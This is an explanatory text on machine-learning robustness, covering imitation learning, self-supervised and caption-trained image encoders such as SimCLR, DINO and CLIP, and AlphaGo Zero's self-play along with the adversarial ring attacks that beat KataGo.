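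The team tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. With ordinary behaviour cloning, adding more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings contained no examples of getting free. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those situations, and later policies learned to escape.

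DAgger abandons the fixed dataset explicitly because of distribution shift. But it still needs labels, and it demands more of the expert, who has to judge the situations that the learner's own policy leads to. Only the Mario experiment needed no human labels, because a program acted as the expert.

### Does copying always go wrong over time?

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, without additional assumptions, no method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can question the expert as DAgger does. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reaches a more favourable result for plain copying by assuming that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one policy with shared parameters handles every step, and that some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly. If the developer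 then trains with the loss $-\log p$, the bound on how much worse the learner performs than the expert, for a given number of demonstrations, grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. Questioning the expert brings no further improvement in general.

This does not contradict the formula of Ross and colleagues, which starts from a given error rate and allows for the most harmful errors. Nor does it account for their experimental results. The kart's controller was a linear function of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image, which probably could not reproduce a human driver exactly. Foster and colleagues think that the benefits of questioning the expert are likely real in practice and that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

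Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make matters much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that is stable by itself. It also finds that expert data with good coverage avoid the problem, so a developer may be able to keep a fixed training set if the expert strays off course on purpose while recording it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that changing only the learning procedure cannot rule out this exponential growth. It instead studies policies that commit to several actions at a time, and demonstrations in which the expert deliberately explores.

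The exponential growth is also a worst case. Foster and colleagues trained a policy to copy an expert on a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, and the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's did not grow with the length of the walk.

### Other responses to fragility

Fragility can also be a reason to collect better labelled data. Pomerleau concluded from the ditch example that networks must train on a wide enough variety of situations. More varied images did help with the repainted ImageNet, but Taori and colleagues found small and unreliable gains on natural shifts.

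Adversarial training deliberately adds difficult cases to the training data. According to Heaven, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues warned that making a network resistant to one kind of attack may weaken it against others. A team under Pushmeet Kohli at DeepMind proposed making it a requirement of training that small changes to an input cannot change the output. That could help against slightly altered pixels, but moving a cow from grass to a beach changes much more of the image.

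Other researchers want to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which reason with explicit rules about objects and their relations. Marcus (2020) argues that robust intelligence requires systems with a deep understanding of the world, and cites Bengio's remark that current methods seem weak beyond the training distribution. The Next Web (2021) reports that Bengio, LeCun and Hinton nonetheless expect deep networks to overcome their shortcomings without symbolic AI.

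The two sides agree that recognizers are fragile but disagree about what they lack. Exploration could supply experience if that is what's missing, but a learner with no way to represent objects and rules could explore for years and still rely on shortcuts. Heaven raises the opposite problem for hybrids, that a network with built-in rules is still only as good as the data it learns from.

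## Learning from images without hand-made labels

In self-supervised learning, the developer trains a network on a task whose answers a program can compute from the images. This produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into an embedding. To recognize particular categories, the developer then usually trains a small classifier on the embeddings. This step needs labels, though often far fewer than fully supervised training does.

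### Comparing two views of one image

SimCLR, a method from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it at random and changing its colours. The network has to pick out, from a large batch of such views, the one that came from the same image. The loss for this task is called InfoNCE and comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). In a form adapted from *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), it is

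$$-\log \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau}+e^{s_1/\tau}+\dots+e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

The term $s_0$ is the similarity between the two views of one image, and $s_1$ to $s_K$ are the similarities between the first of these views and $K$ views of other images. As in DeepFace, similarity is the inner product of two embeddings, each scaled to length one. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The formula is the ordinary classification loss, with candidate views in place of categories.

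Suppose one view of a dog photograph has a similarity of 0.8 to the other view of the same photograph, 0.3 to a view of a cat and 0.1 to a view of a bus. With $\tau = 0.5$ the three exponentials are 4.95, 1.82 and 1.22, so the matching view gets a probability of 62% and the loss is 0.48. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the other two to zero, the probability rises to 75% and the loss falls to 0.29.

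Chen and colleagues found that the choice of alterations matters a great deal. If the two views differ in colour, for example, the network can't rely on colour to match them. So the developer still decides what the network should ignore, but does so through the choice of alterations. The network can also still learn shortcuts. Two crops of a cow in a meadow will usually both contain grass, and the network can match them by the grass unless the batch includes other grassy pictures.

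A linear classifier trained on SimCLR's embeddings with ImageNet's labels reached 76.5% accuracy, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels throughout. After further training with only 1% of the labels, SimCLR's five highest-ranked categories included the correct one for 85.8% of images.

### Filling in hidden parts

A masked autoencoder learns by reconstructing missing parts of a picture. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues hide about 75% of each image. For example, they divide a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and hide 147 of them. The encoder processes the other 49, and a smaller network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixel values. After training, the developer discards the decoder.

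Hiding most of an image's patches makes the task of filling them in hard enough to be useful. If only a few were missing, a network could do well by continuing the colours and edges next to each gap. Hiding most patches also makes training at least three times faster, because the encoder skips the hidden ones. After further training with ImageNet's labels, the largest version reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet, the best result at the time for a method that used no other images.

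### Matching a slowly updated copy

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2 and DINOv3. It uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. A program cuts large and small crops from each image. The teacher receives only the large ones and the student receives both kinds. Each network outputs probabilities over a set of categories that have no names or fixed meaning, and the student learns to match the teacher by minimising

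$$-\sum_k P_t(k)\,\log P_s(k)$$

where $P_t$ is the teacher's output for one crop and $P_s$ the student's output for another crop of the same image. A student that receives only a dog's ear should therefore give the same answer as a teacher that receives the whole dog.

The loss changes only the student's weights, $\theta_s$. The teacher's weights, $\theta_t$, follow them slowly. *Self-Supervised Learning of Phenotypic Representations from Cell Images with Weak Labels* (2022), which applies DINO to microscope pictures, gives the rule as

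$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$, each update moves the teacher 1% of the way towards the student. The teacher is thus an average of many recent versions of the student, and its outputs fluctuate less than the student's.

Both networks could give the same output for every image, which would make them agree perfectly and teach them nothing. InfoNCE prevents this by comparing each image with others. DINO instead adjusts the teacher's outputs so that no single category dominates and the probabilities don't spread evenly over all of them. *Bootstrap your own latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) describes another method that also works without comparison images. A linear classifier on its ResNet-50 embeddings reached 74.3% on ImageNet. DINO reached 80.1% with a transformer. DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine DINO's task with a masked one, in which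 the student predicts the teacher's output for hidden patches.

### Captions as weak labels

CLIP learns from images and the text that accompanies them on the web. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained one encoder for images and another for text on 400 million such pairs. Within each batch, the loss raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to all the other captions. This is the InfoNCE loss again, applied once to find the caption for each image and once to find the image for each caption. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so only 32,768 of the roughly 1.07 billion possible image-caption combinations were correct.

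The team first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption. Training it to predict only which caption belongs to which image was far more efficient.

A trained CLIP can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each category, and the program picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which had learned from 1.28 million labelled examples.

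People wrote the captions, so CLIP does depend on human annotation. But they weren't labelling the images from a fixed list of categories, and the captions are often a poor guide to which category an image belongs in. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. One picture in the category "rocking chair" is titled "SILENT ROCKER". The title contained the category's name for 52% of the photographs, and the title, tags and description together contained it for 94%. These photographs are an unusually favourable case because they had been selected for ImageNet. In a more general collection of 15 million Flickr pictures, only 11% had text that named exactly one ImageNet category.

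A caption can also contain more information than a label, such as the model of a car or what a person is doing. Researchers have not agreed on what to call training on captions. Radford and colleagues list four earlier papers that each use a different term for their methods: unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

### Accuracy on shifted images

In 2021, Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural shifts, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted sets by up to 75%. Fang and colleagues reported that most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost 6.

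Models that learn from images alone have since caught up. The table gives further results from *DINOv3*, again for a linear classifier trained with ImageNet's labels on top of an unchanged encoder. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

| Model | Learned from | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | Images | 84.8% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
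| Web-DINO | Images | 85.9% | 75.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| DINOv2 | Images | 87.3% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3 | Images | 88.4% | 91.1% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and captions | 89.1% | 92.2% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| PE Core | Images and captions | 89.3% | 92.2% | 89.0% | 80.2% |
| ViT-22B | Images and category labels | 89.5% | 94.3% | 83.8% | 74.3% |

The four models that learned from images alone are within 4 points of each other on ImageNet but 30 points apart on ImageNet-A, so dropping the labels doesn't by itself make a model robust. Models trained on labels can also be robust. ViT-22B learned from billions of labelled images and has the best score on ImageNet-R, though its test procedure was slightly different. The models also differ in size and training data, so we can't tell from the table which of these matters most.

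Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed some of those differences in *Data or Language Supervision*. They trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images, with the same architecture and number of passes, and gave only CLIP the captions. With a labelled linear classifier on top, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. The captions made no difference to robustness here, but they did help with fine distinctions. CLIP identified 74.7% of car models correctly and DINO 54.1%.

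The two shifts in this experiment were mild because both test sets were attempts to re-create an existing one, and a harsher test might have separated the models. Liu and colleagues also compared pairs of images on which the two encoders disagreed, and found that DINO responds more to colour and style while CLIP responds more to the kind of object. DINO could therefore do worse than CLIP on drawings, which the team did not test. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), the source of Web-DINO, reports that larger-scale training on images alone can match CLIP at answering questions about pictures, but that task does not measure robustness.

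*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) notes that researchers have studied these encoders less under everyday image damage, such as blur or compression, than under deliberate attacks.

### Is it the captions, the loss or the data?

CLIP differed from earlier recognizers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues varied them separately. They trained a CLIP model on 463,622 ImageNet photographs with their Flickr text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with their labels. Both models fell on roughly the same trend line relating accuracy on shifted images to accuracy on familiar ones, and both were far less robust than the original CLIP. Starting from the original CLIP's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

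In a second experiment, they used the 15 million Flickr pictures. They trained an encoder with SimCLR, without any text, and then trained a classifier on the 11% of pictures whose text named one category. The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets. CLIP, trained on all the pictures and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Both had more effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. They also tested SimCLR and similar methods trained only on ImageNet's images and found little or no effective robustness. They concluded that the more varied training images were the main cause of the robustness, and that captions mattered mostly because they make such images easy to collect.

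These comparisons are good evidence about the loss and the captions, because the images stay the same. But the models were weak, with the one trained on Flickr text reaching only 31.5% on ImageNet. Captions might contribute more in a model that has learned to use them well. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues instead that captions do help. The experiments also don't show which property of the data is responsible. A varied collection may teach more general features, or it may contain pictures like those in the tests.

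Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility. About 3% of the sketches in the ImageNet-Sketch test set have near-duplicates in the web collection LAION-400M. CLIP was right on 69% of the sketches with a near-duplicate and 35% of those without any similar picture, so similarity matters.

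To find out how much of CLIP's advantage on sketches comes from close lookalikes in its training data, the team started with 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they removed every training image that resembled it more than any ImageNet training image did, 8.3 million images in all. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14%, so close lookalikes explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

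However, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out, the pruning removed drawings of dogs that resembled a test drawing of a dog but left many drawings of other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* later found that at least 6.4% of a similarly pruned dataset still consisted of drawings and other renditions.

### Removing a whole style

Some of the same researchers therefore removed renditions altogether. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and kept only pictures that the classifiers classified with very high confidence. They then compared CLIP models trained on equal numbers of images.

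| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP loses more than half its accuracy on renditions when they are filtered out of its training data. The filter's measured precision is 98%, so about a million of the 57 million images might not be pure photographs, and a model trained on no renditions at all could be even less accurate.

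The result is narrower than the paper's claim that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalization. On shifted sets of photographs, such as ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as one trained on the full web collection, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet. Web photographs therefore help with other photographs, though much less with drawings. But unusual angles and cluttered rooms may be common in web photographs, which would make these tests fairly familiar too. Nobody has yet filtered such photographs out of the training data.

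In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on other styles, such as clip art and paintings, helps a model recognize sketches. They kept the training sets comparable in size and tested every model on sketches of the same categories.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
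| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of different categories from the answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of categories not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

Variety helps, since adding other styles raised accuracy by more than ten points without any DomainNet sketches. Accuracy is still 14 points below the best model's. The varied collection didn't help with very simple line drawings.

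The third row is surprising because adding sketches made the model slightly worse at sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows a cat, a chair or something else from a short list of categories, being a sketch is evidence for those categories and against all others. The fourth row supports this explanation, because sketches of things outside the test's categories can't mislead the model in that way.

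They also trained ordinary classifiers on the same images. Like CLIP, these classifiers were more robust when the data was more varied, but CLIP was consistently more robust than they were. This is some evidence against Fang and colleagues' view that captions and the loss hardly matter. Both teams agree that the variety of the images matters, and so far the evidence for that is much stronger than the evidence that captions or the loss matter.

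An unlabelled collection still has a distribution, shaped by the people who gathered it. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's image-text pairs using a list of 500,000 search terms, taking at most 20,000 pairs for each. The kinds of images those searches rarely returned are therefore rare in CLIP's training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that such models need different methods of further training for data that are truly new to them.

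### When labels bring the shortcuts back

An encoder's embeddings can describe both an animal and its background. Training a classifier on these embeddings with labels determines which of the two it uses, and with the earlier cow and camel images, it would learn to rely heavily on the background. Self-supervised training of the encoder doesn't prevent this.

When Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings with ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and improved clearly only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. Using fewer labels lessened the effect. With 16 labelled examples per category, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was still less robust. The loss on ImageNet-R was larger in *The Geometry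 of Robustness*, where further training changed the whole CLIP model.

Shortcuts are a plausible cause, but Radford and colleagues say they have no confident explanation. The zero-shot classifier can also use any misleading pattern that the web captions share with the test. And a good encoder can still perform well on shifted images when its classifier is trained on labels. All the DINOv3 scores above come from such a classifier, and they are among the best on those images.

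### Recognizing individuals

The closest evidence on how well general encoders might tell individual faces apart comes from tests on buildings and works of art. *DINOv3* reports a test of matching modern street views of Amsterdam with archive photographs of the same places. Each model ranks the pictures by the similarity of their embeddings, much as a face recognizer does. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, DINOv3 scored 56.5, PE Core 23.1 and SigLIP 2 15.5. Captions seldom identify a particular house, which may be why PE Core and SigLIP 2, which were trained on captions, do so much worse here than on ImageNet's categories.

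Faces are harder because two crops of one photograph show the person at the same age, in the same light and through the same camera, so a network can match them without learning to recognize that person 30 years later. If the batch contains another photograph of the same person, InfoNCE also pushes the embeddings of the two photographs apart. To avoid this, the developer needs identity labels showing which photographs are of the same person.

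Synthetic faces provide identity labels without collecting pictures of real people. An image generator produces many pictures of each invented person, so it is already known which pictures show the same person. According to *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), researchers turned to this method mainly because several datasets of real faces had been withdrawn and because of possible legal consequences, rather than because recognizers were fragile. The pictures of one invented person must vary enough to be useful for training, while different people must remain distinguishable. Early synthetic datasets did not achieve this well, and recognizers trained on them were weaker. Recognizers trained on newer datasets, such as MorphFace and Vec2Face, match those trained on real faces, and those trained on VariFace have sometimes done better. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) also argues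 that synthetic data can give reliable recognition without compromising privacy.

In principle, a developer could also generate more pictures of whatever the real data lack, such as faces in deep shadow or people from a group that was rare in training. But the generator was itself trained on real photographs. If few of those showed elderly people, its pictures of elderly people may be too alike or wrong, and generating more of them would not add the missing variety.

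## Self-play in Go: how it works and where it fails

A program that learns by playing a game against itself needs no photographs, captions or recorded games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, started with little more than the rules. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 crossing points of a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes Go as a game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing. A computer can therefore work out where any sequence of moves leads and who has won, without a human judge.

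### How search improves on the network

AlphaGo Zero has one convolutional network, which takes the current position $s$ and the last few positions as input and produces two outputs. The first, $p$, is a probability for each possible move. The second, $v$, estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

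Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, the search records the network's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of times it has tried the move, $N(s,a)$, and the average value of the positions the move led to, $Q(s,a)$. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest

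$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position once, and the search uses the result to update the averages of all the moves that led there. The second part of the formula favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The constant $k$ sets how much this matters.

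Suppose there are only two legal moves and $k$ is 1. The network gives move A a probability of 90% and move B 10%. So far the search has tried A 15 times, with an average value of 0.1, and B once, with a value of 0.2. Move A scores $0.1 + 0.9 \times 4/16 = 0.325$ and move B scores $0.2 + 0.1 \times 4/2 = 0.4$, so the next simulation tries B.

After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program turns the counts into probabilities:

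$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, each move's probability is its share of the simulations. If B kept doing well and received 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, its probability would be 75%, although the network had given it only 10%. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the program always plays the move it tried most.

The search makes the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated their programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games. The final network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search.

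### Where the labels come from

To produce training data, the program plays whole games against itself, with the same network choosing the moves for both sides. When a game ends, a scoring program applies the rules and determines the winner. Each position goes into the training data with two targets: the search probabilities $\pi$, and the result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The network's weights $\theta$ then change to reduce the loss

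$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the network for predicting the wrong result. The second is the usual classification loss, with the search probabilities in place of a single correct category. The third discourages large weights to limit overfitting, and its coefficient $c$ is only 0.0001.

In the example, if the network gave the position a value of 0.2 but the player to move lost, the first term is $(-1-0.2)^2 = 1.44$. The second term is 1.75, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network gave A 25% and B 75%.

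AlphaGo Zero learns from labels that a program computes from the rules and the search. Search usually selects much stronger moves than the network does alone, so the network learns to copy the search's move probabilities. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. Game results can correct mistakes in the network's value estimates, because if it overestimates its chances in some kind of position, it will lose games from there. But it loses only if its opponent, which uses the same network, can exploit the mistake.

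Silver and colleagues still supplied some human knowledge: the rules of Go, a network design suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing important.

They also had to find a substitute for the dice that Tesauro credited with forcing his backgammon program into new positions. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random in proportion to the search counts. The team also mixed noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search:

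$$P(s,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$$

Here $\eta$ is a set of random numbers that add up to 1. The noise gives every move some chance of being tried, though the search can still reject bad ones.

After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best network generated games in rounds of 25,000, and training used positions from the most recent 500,000 games.

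### AlphaGo Zero's results

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, with two hours of thinking time for each side. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

In the second run, a larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. Master used the same kind of network and learning method but started from human games and had some hand-designed inputs. The 89–11 result is therefore better evidence about the value of human data than the 100–0 result against AlphaGo Lee, which differed in many other ways. However, it doesn't separate the effect of human data from that of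 the hand-designed inputs.

For a more direct comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. It chose the same move as the human expert in 60.4% of test positions, more than the self-taught network or any earlier program. It also played better at first, but the self-taught network beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

The human-trained network's target was always the move a person had played, even if it was a mistake, whereas the self-taught network's targets came from a search that grew stronger as training continued.

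A fixed collection of games also made it harder for a network to learn to tell who was winning. Every position in a game is labelled with the same final result, so the network can memorise results instead of learning to judge positions. To prevent this, Silver and colleagues gave the result only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on human games. Self-play reduced the problem by constantly supplying new games.

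AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard human techniques and came to choose some corner sequences that professionals had not known. But it learned ladders surprisingly late, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and a single distant stone in the group's path can decide whether the group escapes.

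The architecture may be part of the reason. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks' internal signals could be used to predict which ladders would work. The predictions were 59% accurate for a convolutional network and 80% accurate for one that also had transformer layers, which can connect distant points directly. Both networks had learned from human games, so self-play did not cause the difficulty in this case.

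### Beating KataGo by playing badly

In theory, self-play should produce robust players. Idealised versions provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, because each copy of the player can win by exploiting any weakness in the other. But real training can fall short of this. In rock-paper-scissors, two copies that always play rock will draw every game and may never discover that paper beats them both.

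In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. Whenever its search reached KataGo's turn, it sent the position to KataGo's network and used the output as the reply. It had no direct access to the network's weights.

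A random player would lose every game against KataGo and learn little. The team therefore first trained the adversary against an early, weaker version of KataGo, switched to stronger versions as the adversary improved, and then let KataGo search more deeply.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The team then blocked KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which exploited a different weakness. Training the second adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

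The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

Researchers measure the depth of KataGo's search in visits, which correspond to simulations. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72% when it used ten million. More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

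The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. Researchers had argued that such circles are rare among strong players in games like Go, so a program that beats the best humans should also beat anyone those humans can beat.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on KGS, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a user mentions a much weaker amateur who also reported success.

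Other programs have the same weakness. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it predicted their replies as if they were KataGo's. Human players have used ring attacks to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo.

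In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. The table shows how often new adversaries won.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
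| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's main developer, who posts as lightvector, explained in the same thread that training on the hand-made positions at first helped KataGo mostly in positions a few moves before the capture. An attacker could still win by making the capture inevitable earlier. The network learns to judge those earlier positions only after it can judge the later ones, so the correction takes many rounds of training to spread back through the game.

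Deeper search gave KataGo some protection. The ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, according to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research. But an adversary trained against the May 2024 version succeeded more than 27% of the time at the same search depth.

The "gift" attack relies on a rule against repeating an earlier board position, not on a ring. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture, which revives a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead. KataGo trained under that rule, and one of its inputs even marks the moves it forbids. Deeper search protects against this attack better than against rings.

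For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. During the defence stages, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, usually more than 95% of the time with a moderate amount of search.

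The defended KataGo was still vulnerable to new adversaries. The ninth adversary, which trained against its final version, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. The separate adversary had no access to the intermediate versions, yet it won 81% at 512 visits after using less than 5% as much computing as the defended KataGo. The defence did make winning harder for this adversary, whose win rate was only 4% at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues' original adversary, by contrast, had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at greater search depths too.

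All these adversaries except the one with the gift attack used rings. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but people hardly notice such differences and find the correct defence about equally easy in every case. KataGo learned to defend against particular rings without learning a rule that covered rings in general. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to defend against a fixed attack takes little computing, and they think training against enough different attacks might eventually work. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

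The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in case convolution caused the weakness, and trained it only on its own games. With 32,768 visits the new program played at about the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits.

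### Is self-play to blame?

Ring attacks beat many different programs, nearly all of which used a convolutional network and trained by self-play. After a transformer-based program also lost, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play the likely remaining cause. They suggest that playing against an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may discourage exploration. The program can then settle on a way of judging groups that works in the games it plays but fails on rings. They also acknowledge that the problem might lie in deep learning more generally.

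Even over millions of games, a program can practise only a tiny fraction of Go's positions. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games of at most 722 moves each, so they contained at most 3.5 billion positions, out of about $10^{172}$. In self-play, those positions come from moves the program already favours. Random noise can change an individual move, but a large ring of stones takes many moves by both players, so noise alone would rarely produce one.

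David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggests that the network may miscount the empty points next to a ring-shaped group. A player has to count these points to judge whether a group can survive. A convolutional network might do this by passing running totals from stone to stone. On a closed ring, the totals could travel round and count the same points twice, making the group look safer than it is. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand, so self-play would put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

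The transformer's defeat suggests that convolution isn't the whole explanation, but the point about rarity applies to any network. A network that misjudged every large ring would make mistakes in at most 0.1% of its training games, which would barely affect its average loss. Many of those games might not reveal the mistake, because if both copies of the network evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it.

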